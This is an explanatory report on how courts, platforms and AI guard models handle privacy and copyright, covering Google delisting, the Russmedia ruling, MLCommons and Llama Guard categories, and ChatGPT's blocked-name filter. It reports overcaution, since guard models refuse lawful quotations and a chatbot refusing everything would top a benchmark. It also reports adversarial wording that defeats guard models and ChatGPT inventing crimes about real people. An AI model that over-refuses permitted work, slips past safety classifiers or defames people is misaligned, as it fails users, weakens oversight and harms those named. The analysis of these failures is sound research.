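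The German act gives researchers a right to data about how platforms detect and block content, unless the platform has overriding interests in keeping it private. Researchers may have to cover the platform's costs. They could use the data to check how often reviewers agreed with users' flags, but this would leave out users who saw the warning and gave up. A proper estimate would therefore need a random sample, as with Content ID.

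The directive requires the Commission to review it no sooner than 7 June 2026. At COMMUNIA's event in May, Sabina Tsakova of the Commission's copyright unit said the evaluation had formally started, and that an outside contractor was running a survey and preparing case studies that would include Article 17. On 18 May the Commission invited evidence on how well the 2019 rules were working, in *Commission seeks views for the review of EU copyright rules* (2026). The Authors' Rights Initiative's *Report on the review of the 2019 EU rules on copyright* (2026) counted 432 responses. In July the European Commission (2026) told the European Parliament that it was still preparing the review.

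The Commission seems more interested in new problems than in rewriting Article 17. Szczepanski (2026), in *Copyright*, a report for the news site Electron Libre, wrote that it was avoiding reopening the directive and preferred a separate initiative on matters such as generative AI and live piracy. A later consultation fits that account. According to the European Commission's *La Commission sollicite un retour d’information sur les défis*, the consultation ran until 3 November 2026 and covered AI, online piracy of content such as live events, payments to performers and music producers, and scientific research. Upload filters were not a separate topic, so new official evidence on overblocking is more likely to come from the contractor's case studies.

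## Search delisting and the screening of sensitive adverts in Europe

European data protection law also requires private companies to weigh people's rights, often with less measurable evidence than a copyright filter has. Since 2014, search engines have had to decide on request whether a person's privacy outweighs the public's interest in finding a web page about them. In December 2025 the CJEU ruled that an online marketplace must look for sensitive personal data in adverts before publishing them, and check that the advertiser is the person described or has that person's consent.

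### What a search engine has to weigh

In 1998 the Spanish newspaper *La Vanguardia* printed two notices about the auction of Mario Costeja González's property. He owed social security debts. More than ten years later, a Google search for his name still led to the notices. The Spanish data protection authority refused to make the newspaper remove them, because a ministry had ordered their publication, but it upheld his complaint against Google. Google challenged the decision, and the case went to the CJEU as *Google Spain*.

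The court held in May 2014 that a search engine must remove a link from the results for a person's name if the information it leads to is inadequate, irrelevant, no longer relevant or excessive, even if that information is true and its publication was lawful. The page stays online and other searches can still find it. The balancing test resembles the one for legitimate interests, but it favours privacy by default. In the passage that the European Audiovisual Observatory reproduces, privacy rights prevail "as a rule" over both the search engine's economic interest and the public's interest in finding the page by name, unless there are particular reasons to decide otherwise, such as the person's role in public life.

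Sensitive data raised a harder problem because search engines index pages without asking for consent. The GDPR generally prohibits processing data about someone's health, sex life, religion or political opinions unless an exception such as explicit consent applies, and it restricts processing data about criminal convictions. The CJEU dealt with this problem in *GC and Others* (2019), which concerned four people whose delisting requests Google had refused. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Key Findings From the Latest 'Right To Be Forgotten' Cases*, the French regulator had agreed with Google in all four cases.

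The court held that the prohibition applies to search engines, but only within their "responsibilities, powers and capabilities", a phrase that the European Law Blog's *GC & others vs CNIL and Google* (2019) quotes from the judgment. In practice, a search engine has to check a page only after someone complains about it. It may then keep a link to sensitive data only if, as the CJEU put it, the link is "strictly necessary" for the freedom of information of people who might look for the page.

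For reports of criminal proceedings, the court gave a longer list of factors in its *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2019), including the seriousness of the offence, the outcome of the case, the time that has passed, the person's role in public life, and the public's interest at the time of the request. Even if a link stays, the search engine must order the results so that they reflect the current legal position. One of the four applicants had been investigated over the funding of a political party, and a judge later closed the case against him. A page reporting that outcome would have to appear above the old reports of the investigation.

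In *TU and RE* (2022), two managers of an investment group asked Google to delist articles that criticised the group's investment model and, they said, contained false claims. Axios' *Google must remove inaccurate search data if asked, EU court rules* (2022) reports that Google refused because it did not know whether the articles were accurate. Under the CJEU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-460/20* (2022), a search engine must delist information that the requester proves to be manifestly inaccurate, and it cannot insist on a court judgment against the publisher. The requester only has to supply evidence that they could reasonably be expected to find. The search engine does not have to look for facts itself, as Addleshaw Goddard's *Google must take down search results with manifestly inaccurate personal data* explains.

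The court dealt with missing facts by deciding who has to supply them. Robodebt also left individuals to find the evidence, but there the government was demanding money from them. In a delisting case, someone who can't prove that an article is false is left with an unwelcome search result, which can still be serious.

### How Google decides

A person who wants a page delisted fills in a web form with the page's address, the name to which the delisting should apply, and an explanation. Google then considers four questions, according to Google's *European privacy requests Search removals FAQs*:

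1. Is there enough information to decide?
2. Does the person have a connection to a European country?
3. Does the page appear in results for the name, and does the name appear on the page?
4. Is the information inadequate, irrelevant or excessive, and is there a public interest in keeping it available?

Software can answer much of the third question by running a search and reading the page. Nearly all of the legal judgment goes into answering the fourth.

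Google once decided delisting requests without any automation, according to *Five Years of the Right to be Forgotten* (Bertram, Bursztein and colleagues, 2019), a study by its own staff. In the first two months, the median request took 85 days because reviewers were still working out what counted as "irrelevant" or "excessive". After January 2017, the median was 6 days. Much of the work was turning the standard into something closer to a set of rules, as Kaplow's theory would suggest.

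Google now uses automated triage to pick out straightforward requests, which software can decide, and sends the rest to trained reviewers, some of whom work for outside contractors. Reviewers can refer difficult cases to senior staff and lawyers. Google's *Right to be Forgotten Overview* gives only one example of a straightforward case, an erroneous request, and does not state what share of requests software decides alone. The British English version of the page, *Right to be forgotten overview*, still describes only manual review.

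Automating the simplest cases could save a lot of work. Bertram and colleagues found that about a quarter of requests failed because of the requester's mistakes, such as an incomplete web address. Among the correctly filed addresses, a fifth led to pages that did not mention the person, and Google delisted all of these.

Reviewers also record the type of requester, the type of site and the subject of the page. Outcomes vary widely by content. These figures cover January 2016 to May 2019 and exclude misfiled addresses.

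| Content of the page | Pages | Share delisted |
|---|---|---|
| Professional information | 331,693 | 20.7% |
| Name not found | 278,087 | 100% |
| Miscellaneous | 226,681 | 70.4% |
| Written by the requester | 127,130 | 34.4% |
| Crime | 119,318 | 48.2% |
| Professional wrongdoing | 115,438 | 19.5% |
| Personal information, such as a home address | 106,996 | 96.8% |
| Politics | 48,784 | 3.4% |
| Sensitive personal information | 34,530 | 92.6% |

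Based on this table, a crude classifier that knew only the content category and always gave the more common answer for that category would match Google's decisions on about 81 percent of pages, compared with 55 percent for delisting everything. But it would match only 52 percent for crime, where a wrong decision can do the most harm to either side. A better classifier would also read the page, though it would still lack any facts the requester gave the reviewer.

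The delisting rate also varied widely with who made the request. Google delisted 77.2 percent of the pages that minors asked it to delist, 46.5 percent for other private individuals, 37.7 percent for public figures outside government, and 13.2 percent for politicians and officials. It delisted nothing for companies, because the right to delisting belongs to people.

The thousand most frequent requesters, mostly law firms and reputation management agencies, made 16.3 percent of the requests but obtained 23.4 percent of the delistings. Their success rate was about 64 percent, compared with 41 percent for everyone else. These frequent requesters may choose better cases or explain them better, but the study's data don't show which.

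Over the full five years, people asked Google to delist 3.2 million pages, and it delisted 44.5 percent. By February 2025 the total had reached 6.8 million pages from 1.73 million requests, according to Google's *Requests to delist content under European privacy law*, and Google had delisted 51.3 percent of the pages it had finished reviewing. The higher rate may not mean that Google delists pages more readily, because it leaves out requests that need more information, and excluding misfiled addresses from the older data raises the rate for 2016 to 2019 to about 55 percent.

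### Mistakes and who notices them

None of these rates measures how often Google's decisions are correct. A businessman convicted of benefit fraud sent Google documents as proof that he had been acquitted, and reviewers delisted 150 pages. He later asked Google to delist pages about another conviction, for forging court documents about his acquittal. The reviewers re-examined his documents, realised they were fake and restored all 150 pages. Without this second request, the first delisting would have stayed in the data as correct, and a classifier trained on that data would have learned from the mistake.

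Someone whose request fails can ask a data protection authority to review the decision, but nobody is as well placed to contest a wrongful delisting. People searching for the name don't know that a result is missing. Website owners can ask Google to reconsider, but in February 2024 the Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Removed Details From Right To Be Forgotten EU Takedown Notices* reported that Google had stopped telling them which pages it had delisted. This makes it hard for a newspaper to object, but it also protects requesters, because a newspaper that knows which article has disappeared can often guess who complained.

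### An old conviction and a new candidate

The right answer to a delisting request can change while the page stays exactly the same. Suppose a court fines a builder for tax fraud in 2015, and the local newspaper reports it. Under the law of his country, the conviction becomes "spent" after five years, which means that he can officially put it behind him. This is how the factors would probably apply if he asked for delisting at different times:

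| Year of request | His situation | Likely decision |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | The conviction is recent and he still runs the firm | Keep the link |
| 2022 | The conviction is spent and he works for someone else | Delist |
| 2026 | He is running for mayor and promises to fix the town's finances | Keep the link |
| 2040 | He lost, and has been out of politics for 14 years | Probably delist |

Google says it tends to favour delisting spent convictions and is less likely to delist information about political candidates. After someone leaves public life, it considers how senior the role was and how long ago it ended. A classifier given only the article and the builder's name would produce the same score in all four years. If its developers had labelled the example in 2022, the classifier would help the candidate hide his conviction from voters in 2026.

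In one of Google's published examples, a student in Austria had faced legal proceedings, later dropped, over banned nationalist lyrics on an invitation to a fraternity event. Google delisted all 12 pages because he had been a student at the time and was not involved in politics. If he ever ran for parliament, the second reason would no longer hold. In another case, Google refused to delist a Wikipedia page about a prominent former politician's conviction, which he said was spent, because of his public role and the importance of the conviction.

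Developers could add the date, the rules on spent convictions and the official lists of candidates to the classifier's input. That would help, although the builder might share his name with a candidate in another town. The extra input would make no difference, though, unless someone asked for a new decision. The builder got the article delisted in 2022, so he has no reason to contact Google in 2026, and the newspaper may not know that the link has gone. The court tied its test to the time of the request, and none of the three rulings sets out a duty to check old delistings when people's circumstances change.

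### The *Russmedia* case

Search engines can wait for a request before they act, but the CJEU ruled that a Romanian online marketplace could not wait for a complaint. On 1 August 2018, an unidentified person posted an advert on publi24.ro falsely claiming that a woman was offering sexual services, with her photographs and phone number. The site's owner, Russmedia, removed it within an hour of her complaint, but other websites had already copied it. A Romanian court awarded her €7,000. An appeal court reversed the award because it found that Russmedia was merely hosting a user's content, and a further appeal brought the case to the CJEU.

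The court ruled on 2 December 2025 that Russmedia was a controller of the data in the advert, the GDPR's term for someone who determines why and how personal data are processed. Korpisaari's analysis for the Nordic journal *Lov&Data*, *The CJEU's Russmedia Judgment* (2026), describes it as a joint controller with the user who posted the advert. According to the CJEU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-492/23* (2025), a marketplace in this position must:

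1. identify adverts containing sensitive data before publishing them;
2. check whether the advertiser is the person whose data appear;
3. if not, refuse the advert unless that person has explicitly consented or another GDPR exception applies; and
4. take security measures to prevent other sites from copying and unlawfully republishing such adverts.

Russmedia could not rely on the EU rule that generally protects hosts from liability for content they don't know is illegal. Removing the advert within an hour would normally be a good response, but without that protection it did not settle whether the company was liable.

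### What the advert shows and what it leaves out

A classifier can do much of the first step. An advert for sexual services is easy to recognise, and current language models can detect less direct references to someone's health or religion. The classifier also doesn't have to determine whether the advert is true. Woods (2025), in *Image Rights and False Claims, Data Protection and Intermediary Immunity*, notes that the court treated false claims about the woman's sex life as sensitive data.

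The category of sensitive data is not clearly defined, though, and the court wants companies to interpret it broadly. Keller (2026), in *Seven Arguments for Limiting Russmedia's Reach in European Courts*, asks about a post wishing someone a happy Diwali, which may reveal a religion, and a photo of a person in a wheelchair, which may reveal a disability. Both might count as sensitive. A detector set to catch every such hint would flag many ordinary posts.

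The remaining steps depend on facts outside the advert. Suppose a dating advert has a photograph, a phone number and the text "Gay man, 34, Cluj, looking for a serious relationship". The man in the photograph may have written it, or a colleague could have written an identical advert to humiliate him.

| What the marketplace must find out | Can a classifier tell from the advert? | What else would help |
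|---|---|---|
| Does it contain sensitive data? | Usually | A human reviewer for doubtful cases |
| Is the advertiser the man described? | No | An identity check |
| If not, has he explicitly consented? | No | Confirmation from the man himself |
| Does another exception apply? | Occasionally | For example, proof that he had already made the information public |

A better model would not change the second and third rows, but a simple check sometimes could. A marketplace could text a code to the phone number in the advert and publish only if the advertiser entered it. In *Russmedia* the code would have gone to the victim, and the advert would probably never have appeared. But someone could evade the check by posting her photographs with a different number. Comparing the photographs with a live selfie would be a stronger check, but using facial recognition to identify someone means processing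 biometric data, which the GDPR also treats as sensitive.

Identity checks would also fall mostly on people who had done nothing wrong. Suppose a marketplace receives a million adverts, of which 10,000 contain sensitive data and 100 of those are malicious fakes. All the others are lawful. If a detector catches 95 percent of the sensitive adverts, including 95 of the fakes, and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest, it flags 19,400 adverts. The marketplace can ask all 19,400 advertisers for identification to stop 95 fakes. If it finds that too expensive and refuses every flagged advert, it wrongly refuses 19,305 lawful ones.

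For the woman in *Russmedia*, however, even a fast removal came too late. The harm from one fake advert can justify many identity checks, and most genuine advertisers could pass one in a few minutes. Refusing all the flagged adverts is much harder to defend, since it would exclude people from a dating section for mentioning their sexuality.

### How far the ruling reaches

Lawyers disagree about which companies have these duties. The case concerned adverts on a marketplace, and the court relied partly on terms of use that let Russmedia copy, modify and pass on users' content for its own purposes. Reed Smith, a law firm, suggests that platforms with narrower terms might not be controllers. But terms like Russmedia's are common, and Keller doubts that milder wording would be more than a superficial change. Taylor Wessing (2025), another firm, finds it hard to think of a platform for user content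 that would avoid these duties. Woods thinks that much of the court's reasoning could apply to other services that allow anonymous posts and earn money from advertising.

A narrower reading would limit the duties to places where harmful adverts are foreseeable. Lewis Silkin's *When an ad reveals too much* (2025) leaves open whether the ruling covers only publishers that know, or ought to know, that they are likely to receive adverts with sensitive data. This limit would make sense for a site like Publi24, which could then check adverts in its personal section but not those for used furniture. Keller finds the idea plausible but points out that the court never discussed the site's sections and seemed to think that running a general advertising platform was enough to trigger the duties.

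It is also unclear how much checking is enough. The court requires "appropriate" measures, judged by the context and the risks, so the duty to screen is itself a standard. Linklaters' *Does Russmedia mean indeterminate liability for online platforms* (February 2026) notes that the court did not say which measures would qualify. Bird & Bird's *CJEU's Russmedia decision* questions whether small companies, or platforms with very large numbers of adverts, could manage the screening. Woods adds that nobody knows what level of identity check would be enough, and that anonymous posting may become difficult.

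EU law prohibits governments from requiring platforms to monitor everything that users post. In *Russmedia*, the court said that the duty to screen adverts was not general monitoring but, as Woods points out, did not explain why. A marketplace can hardly find the adverts that contain sensitive data without scanning all of them. The court weighed freedom of expression in the 2022 Polish case on upload filters, but Keller notes that the only fundamental rights it discussed in *Russmedia* were privacy and data protection.

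Existing guidance doesn't fill the gap. Chafiol (2025), in *Toward A Two-Tier Liability Regime For Online Platforms*, reads the *Russmedia* ruling as confirming earlier guidelines from the European Data Protection Board, where national regulators coordinate. Those guidelines cover the overlap between the GDPR and the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms. Woods observes that the board looked at how the Act affects data protection, while *Russmedia* raises the reverse question. The Act has replaced the hosting rules that the court interpreted, and its wording on the GDPR differs slightly, so a later court could reach another result. Keller lists this among seven possible ways to limit the ruling and finds none of them entirely convincing alone.

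In the meantime, Keller expects platforms to install whatever filters they can afford, ban more lawful content in their terms of use, and remove doubtful posts rather than risk a lawsuit. The Digital Services Act gives users a right to be told about a removal and to appeal it. She warns that the court has given platforms a strong argument that these rights no longer apply, because it based the screening duty on the GDPR instead. If that argument succeeds, a man whose genuine dating advert is removed might never learn why or get a chance to show that it was his.

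## The privacy and intellectual property categories in AI safety classifiers

AI developers often check for privacy and copyright problems with the same guard model they use to detect hate speech and bomb-making instructions. Several of these models take their categories from MLCommons, a consortium of companies and academics. The MLCommons "Privacy" category covers much less than privacy law does, while "Intellectual Property" includes anything that might break intellectual property law, with no explanation of how to tell whether something does.

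*Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) presented the first version of the list. It had 13 categories of hazardous content, but the consortium had tests for only seven of them. Meta trained Llama Guard 3 on that list a few months later. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes version 1.0, which has 12 categories and is part of AILuminate, a benchmark that grades chatbots on how often they give harmful answers.

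### What the two definitions cover

Under AILuminate, a response violates privacy if it contains sensitive, non-public personal information that "could undermine someone's physical, digital, or financial security". The examples are home and IP addresses, login details, and bank or credit card numbers. Publicly available information about a person is acceptable. Meta's official description of Llama-Guard-3-8B defines privacy in nearly the same words.

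This test is narrower than EU data protection law in some ways and stricter in others, as four examples from earlier cases and hypotheticals show.

| Response | AILuminate's privacy category | EU data protection law |
|---|---|---|
| A woman's unlisted address, for a lawyer with court papers | Violation | May be lawful |
| The same address, for her violent former partner | Violation | Unlawful |
| A private person's leaked medical diagnosis | Violation only if it threatens the person's security | Unlawful unless an exception applies |
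| A link to an old newspaper notice about a man's debts | No violation, because the notice is public | A search engine may have to delist it |

The definition doesn't require annotators to weigh the lawyer's reasons against the woman's, but they still have to decide whether the information is sensitive, non-public and dangerous. Annotators often can't tell from the response alone whether an address is in a public register, or even whether it is real, since chatbots sometimes invent such details. The guidance also complicates the exception for public information by listing bank account numbers among the hazardous things that are available on the internet but that AI systems should still avoid.

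AILuminate defines unacceptable responses on intellectual property as those that "may violate the intellectual property rights of some party". Llama Guard 3's definition refers to "any third party" instead. A chatbot is allowed to explain what infringement is, but neither definition includes criteria that an annotator could use to recognise it. The category also combines copyright, trademarks and patents, which have different legal tests.

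AILuminate's short definition of defamation covers responses that are verifiably false and likely to injure a living person's reputation. An annotator can check each of these points separately. The intellectual property definition gives annotators less guidance because it states only the conclusion that a court would reach at the end of a case.

The word "may" makes the category even broader. Hardly anyone can be certain that a quotation is fair use, so a cautious annotator could flag every quotation from a protected work, while a lenient one might flag only complete copies. The paper sets out eight principles to make annotators more consistent. One allows hateful material in educational contexts, but none mentions quotation, criticism or parody.

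### Three raters and a majority vote

MLCommons grades a chatbot by sending it prompts and using an automatic evaluator, a group of language models, to mark each response as violating or not. The consortium trained some of these models on human labels. To get these labels, it collected responses from several AI systems and hired two companies to annotate them. Three raters judged each response together with its prompt, and the majority decided the label.

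Voting corrects careless mistakes. If each rater is right 80 percent of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right in

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896,

or about 90 percent of cases. But if none of the raters knows whether a user has a licence for a song, three votes are little better than one. The vote also gives a response that divided the raters two to one the same label as a response on which they all agreed.

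Raters had to apply the consortium's policy regardless of their own views. Ghosh and colleagues describe the policy as "in no way regionalized". Its developers wrote it in American English, in line with US cultural norms, and held no public comment period.

A single worldwide label can't be right for every copyright question. Agatha Christie's novel *The Murder at the Vicarage* came out in 1930, and its US copyright expired at the start of 2026. In Britain, where copyright lasts for 70 years after the author's death, the novel remains protected until the end of 2046. A chatbot could lawfully print the first chapter for a reader in Boston but probably not for one in London.

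The benchmark also can't show whether a chatbot refuses too much. Its official test has 12,000 prompts, 1,000 for each category, all representing malicious or vulnerable users. Some ask directly for harmful material, while others add a misleading excuse, such as claiming to be a safety researcher. None represents a critic who wants to analyse a verse. A chatbot that refused every prompt would have no violations and earn the top grade, "Excellent", which requires a violation rate of 0.1 percent or less.

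The evaluator tends to err towards flagging violations because its designers prioritized missing as few as possible. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 responses where 20 break the policy, an evaluator that catches 19 of them and wrongly flags 5 percent of the other 980 would report 68 violations. The other grades partly correct for this by comparing each chatbot with a reference system marked by the same evaluator. For example, a chatbot is "Very Good" if its violation rate is at most half the reference's. This makes the ranking fairer, but the violation count is still inaccurate.

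Even the separate grade for intellectual property can reflect other kinds of violations. Raters decided only whether a response was unacceptable under any category, and the benchmark assigns each violation to the category of the prompt. If a request for song lyrics produces a defamatory remark about the singer, the remark counts against the chatbot's intellectual property grade.

### Meta's results in 2024

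Llama Guard 3 can check a user's prompt before the chatbot answers, the chatbot's response before the user sees it, or both. In 2024 Meta tested all three arrangements in English on its largest Llama 3 model. The figures show the change relative to the model without a filter.

| What the filter checked | Intellectual property violations | Privacy violations | False refusals, all categories |
|---|---|---|---|
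| Prompts | −88% | −40% | +95% |
| Responses | −100% | −60% | +25% |
| Both | −100% | −60% | +102% |

Checking responses caught more violations and caused fewer false refusals than checking prompts. One likely reason is that a prompt shows only what the user wants, while a response shows whether the model printed song lyrics or someone's address. Many prompts that look risky lead to harmless answers, and a filter that checks only prompts blocks them.

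The percentages for false refusals are relative increases. If the model alone wrongly refused 4 percent of harmless prompts, checking responses would raise that to 5 percent, and checking prompts would raise it to 7.8 percent. Meta did not break these figures down by category, so they don't show how many lawful requests about copyright or privacy the filter blocked.

The category results may also rest on very few cases. Meta's table gives no counts, but stopping two or three violations out of five would produce the cuts of 40 and 60 percent, and stopping seven out of eight would produce the 88 percent. If the privacy result came from five violations, the filter's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 15 to 95 percent.

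### Chapters, lyrics and fair use

Whether a perfect score on intellectual property means a classifier can handle copyright depends largely on what counted as a violation. In *Intellectual Property*, a discussion thread on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, a developer posting as shacharu complained that Llama Guard marked everything as safe. Meta's staff replied with two examples of violations: a request for the first chapter of *Harry Potter* and a request for the lyrics of a named song.

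Requests for long, unaltered copies of popular works, with no reason given, are among the easiest copyright cases because refusing them is nearly always defensible. A filter can learn to recognise such requests without learning anything about the purpose of a use or its effect on the market.

Fair use matters when someone copies for a purpose the law protects. In another invented test, 20 users request whole chapters they have no right to copy, and 20 critics request short passages they may lawfully quote. One filter blocks all copyrighted text, and another blocks only the unlawful copies.

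| | Blocks all protected text | Blocks only unlawful copies |
|---|---|---|
| Unlawful copies stopped | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Reduction in violations | 100% | 100% |
| Critics wrongly refused | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

The reduction in violations can't distinguish these filters. The false refusals could, but they would be hard to notice in an overall rate. If the 20 critics' prompts were among 2,000 harmless prompts on all subjects, refusing all 20 would raise the false refusal rate by only one percentage point.

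A filter may lack the knowledge to judge even a request for a whole chapter. A request for the first chapter of *Pride and Prejudice* looks like one for the first chapter of *Harry Potter*, but Jane Austen's novel is out of copyright. US copyright still protected *The Murder at the Vicarage* when Meta released Llama Guard 3, and the model's weights did not change when that copyright expired.

Meta acknowledges this problem. It lists intellectual property, along with defamation and elections, among the categories that may require "factual, up-to-date knowledge", and recommends more complex systems for uses where mistakes in these categories would be serious. For copyright, such a system might look up when a book came out and when its author died. Privacy is not on the list, although whether an address is public is also a fact that can change.

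### A new definition and the same verdict

Developers can replace Meta's definition with their own, because Llama Guard takes the list of categories as input along with the conversation. One developer, shacharu, wrote a definition that prohibited references to well-known brands and copyrighted characters, with SpongeBob and Coca-Cola as examples. Llama Guard still classified a request for a new story about SpongeBob and Coca-Cola as "safe".

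Meta's staff explained that Llama Guard tends to rely more on its training than on the instructions it is given, especially when the two conflict. They also thought the request was about protecting brands rather than intellectual property. They suggested using a general Llama 3 chat model instead, or training Llama Guard on a few examples of the new policy.

"Safe" may have been a reasonable legal answer, since merely mentioning Coca-Cola in a story is usually lawful and a story about SpongeBob could be a parody. But the developer had written a plain rule, and the model did not follow it. This is only one example, but it suggests that the labels used to train a guard model can matter more than the definition its users read.

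An experiment at NVIDIA gives some support to this. *AEGIS2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025) compares versions of a guard model trained with different instructions. One had full descriptions of what each category allowed and prohibited, and another had only the category names. Their average F1 scores on four tests were almost the same, at 79.3 and 78.7. F1 combines the share of violations that a model catches with the share of its flags that are correct, and a perfect score is 100. The researchers suspect that the underlying language model had already learned enough about each hazard to need only its name.

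A language model probably needs little more than the name "Violence" to apply that category. The name "Intellectual Property" identifies the subject but doesn't specify how much of a song a critic may quote. The tests measured only whether the models could separate safe from unsafe content in general, so they don't show whether a detailed copyright definition would help.

### Guard models that read a policy

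Newer guard models rely more on written instructions. Meta's Llama Guard 4 documentation, *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, invites developers to customise the description of each category. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, takes a developer's written policy with each item and reasons about how the policy applies before giving a verdict. *Opir* (Stepanov and Smechov, 2026) describes a smaller NVIDIA model for custom policies that can either answer quickly or write out its reasoning.

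Llama Guard 4's suggested definitions also differ from Llama Guard 3's. Privacy now covers "sensitive, personal information about private individuals", which no longer has to be non-public or threaten anyone's security. Read literally, this includes the leaked medical diagnosis but may exclude a politician's home address. The intellectual property category now covers content that violates someone's rights, while Llama Guard 3 also included content that "may" violate them. Annotators and developers must still decide what legally counts as a violation without a definition, though the new wording sounds more lenient.

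A policy-reading model would let a company replace that conclusion with a more specific rule. For instance, the company could allow quotations of up to 160 characters, Germany's limit for text, and require a human to review anything longer. If the law changed, the company could edit the policy the same day instead of paying people to relabel thousands of examples. Whoever wrote the policy would make the legal choices that raters now make one response at a time, and outsiders could at least read the policy if the company published it.

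Even a careful policy can't identify the person asking for an address. It could include an instruction to find out who is asking, but most guard models can only output "safe" or "unsafe".

NVIDIA's annotators could also choose "Needs Caution" when they didn't have enough context to decide. This was the majority label for 3,840 of the 29,048 examples that people annotated, or about 13 percent. The researchers converted all of these labels to "Safe" to make the models in their paper permissive, but other developers could convert them to "Unsafe". Either way, the classifier has no separate label for requests that the annotators couldn't judge.

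The same project shows how little attention copyright gets in general safety data. The original list of categories did not include it. Some annotators described copyright problems in a box for other hazards, and the researchers later grouped these notes under "Copyright/Trademark/Plagiarism", one of nine added categories that they call sparse. Plagiarism is not a legal category. A student who presents Jane Austen's sentences as her own plagiarizes but doesn't infringe copyright.

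### A test based on the GDPR

Because each company tests its guard model against its own policy, a high score may mean only that the model follows that policy. For *POLY-GUARD*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a test from more than 150 published policies and laws, including the GDPR. They used a language model to extract over 1,000 specific rules. Other language models then wrote examples that clearly broke each rule and matching examples on the same topic that complied with it.

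Kang and colleagues ran 19 guard models on the test. These are some of the results for the GDPR.

| Guard model | Violations caught | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 1 | 9.8% | 16.1 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 60.2% | 64.4 |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 24.5% | 32.7 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 3.4% | 6.0 |
| WildGuard (Allen Institute for AI) | 90.2% | 66.4 |
| MDJudge 2 (OpenSafetyLab) | 84.9% | 81.7 |

Llama Guard 4 missed nearly all the GDPR violations, although it did better than its predecessors on average in a separate comparison based on Instagram's rules. This may be because its privacy category is defined as responses that contain sensitive information, while much of the GDPR concerns how organisations collect, use and store data. A request for help collecting customers' data without their consent might not contain anyone's personal information.

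MDJudge 2's much better score doesn't mean it can apply the legitimate interests test. The language models wrote the violations to be explicit, so an example about missing consent will probably mention that consent is missing. Real requests seldom include such a fact. The labels also came from the instructions used to write the examples, not from a lawyer's analysis of each one.

The good scores also dropped under adversarial testing. Kang and colleagues took GDPR violations that five of the strongest models had all caught and added text designed to mislead the models. MDJudge 2 then missed 92 percent of the violations, and WildGuard missed 36 percent. A company that relies on such a filter should expect some users to look for wording that defeats it.

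### One category for privacy and copyright

Some developers combine the two subjects. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* (Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues, August 2026) presents a set of small classifiers for ordinary computers. The researchers reduced AILuminate's 12 categories to seven, partly so that each would have enough training examples. They merged privacy and intellectual property into a single category, "sensitive information", because they regarded both as "information that should not leak". They added company secrets to it because no public collection of corporate leaks was available for training.

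That description fits passwords and trade secrets but not most copyright disputes. The lyrics of a hit song are already public, and the legal question is who may copy them. Keeping an address from a stalker depends on different facts than stopping a company from printing lyrics on mugs, and a classifier that learns both as one category has to rely on features they share.

The merged category worked poorly. On a test with 200 examples from this category, five of the strongest models had F1 scores between 37 and 42, compared with 61 to 78 for physical harm. Llama Guard 3, which had supplied most of the training labels, scored 39. It had missed so much personal data during labelling that the researchers themselves added the correct category to 1,711 artificial examples.

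Cruz Filho and colleagues think the definitions of the weak categories explain the failures better than model size does, since large and small models failed in similar ways. They also say sensitive information had too few training examples. Their experiment can't separate these explanations because they did not train a version that kept privacy and intellectual property apart.

A classifier can put privacy and intellectual property under one heading and still distinguish between them. Opir, a family of classifiers from May 2026, also puts them in one top-level category, but Stepanov and Smechov divide that category into 18 narrower groups and 129 specific labels. Their list has separate categories for harmless content and uncertain cases.

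The detail matters when someone contests a refusal. A musician could show that she has a licence for the lyrics, and a patient could show that the medical record he asked about is his own. If the classifier outputs only "sensitive information", the company doesn't know which kind of proof to ask for.

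## Filters AI companies built after legal complaints

AI companies also build filters in response to particular complaints, and these can be much cruder than a guard model with a privacy or copyright category. Three well-known examples, from OpenAI and Anthropic, each check for something software can find easily instead of addressing a legal question that depends on more facts.

| Filter | Proxy | Legal question it replaces |
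|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's blocked names | A string of text | Would this statement about this person be defamatory or violate data protection law? |
| Anthropic's lyric guardrails | Overlap with known lyrics | Is this copying an infringement, or is it licensed or fair use? |
| Sora 2's character filter | Resemblance to a character | Does copyright protect this version of the character, and does the user need permission? |

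### The names ChatGPT would not produce

In late November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT could not write the name "David Mayer". Cuthbertson (2024) reported in *ChatGPT refuses to say one specific name* that it displayed "I'm unable to produce a response" and ended the chat. A press report in the AI Incident Database, which archives coverage of AI failures, describes ChatGPT stopping partway through an answer and deleting what it had already written. This suggests that a separate program was searching the text for listed names, since a language model would normally just decline to answer.

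Other names had the same effect. 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* found that law professors Jonathan Zittrain and Jonathan Turley were also on the apparent list. The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* added David Faber and Brian Hood. Mind Matters, drawing on a TechCrunch article, mentioned Guido Scorza, a board member of Italy's data protection authority.

Hood, an Australian mayor, had the clearest grievance. ChatGPT claimed that he was among those found guilty in a bribery case at Note Printing Australia, a company owned by the country's central bank, where he had once worked. His lawyers said that he had reported the bribes and had never been charged (Fortune, 2023), and they prepared to sue for defamation. Turley wrote in a 2023 newspaper column that ChatGPT had accused him of sexual harassment, citing a newspaper article that did not exist.

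The other names are harder to explain. Journalists suspected that some of these people had asked OpenAI to remove information about them, but OpenAI would not discuss individual cases. A legal complaint was not enough to get a name blocked. According to another report in the AI Incident Database, ChatGPT produced the name "Mark Walters" normally when tested, although Walters had sued OpenAI for defamation in 2023.

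OpenAI first said that ChatGPT might withhold some information about people to protect their privacy. It then said one of its tools had flagged "David Mayer" by mistake, and it unblocked that name within days. The other names were still blocked at that point. Many users had guessed that the environmentalist David Mayer de Rothschild had requested the block, but he denied it. ZME Science points out that ChatGPT would readily discuss "David de Rothschild", so the filter would have been a poor way to protect him.

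The block applied to everyone with the same name. One David Faber is a presenter on the American business channel CNBC, and another is a former British member of parliament. OpenAI did not explain which one it meant, if either, and the filter could not treat them differently. It would also have ended the chat of a teacher who pasted in a class list containing a third David Faber.

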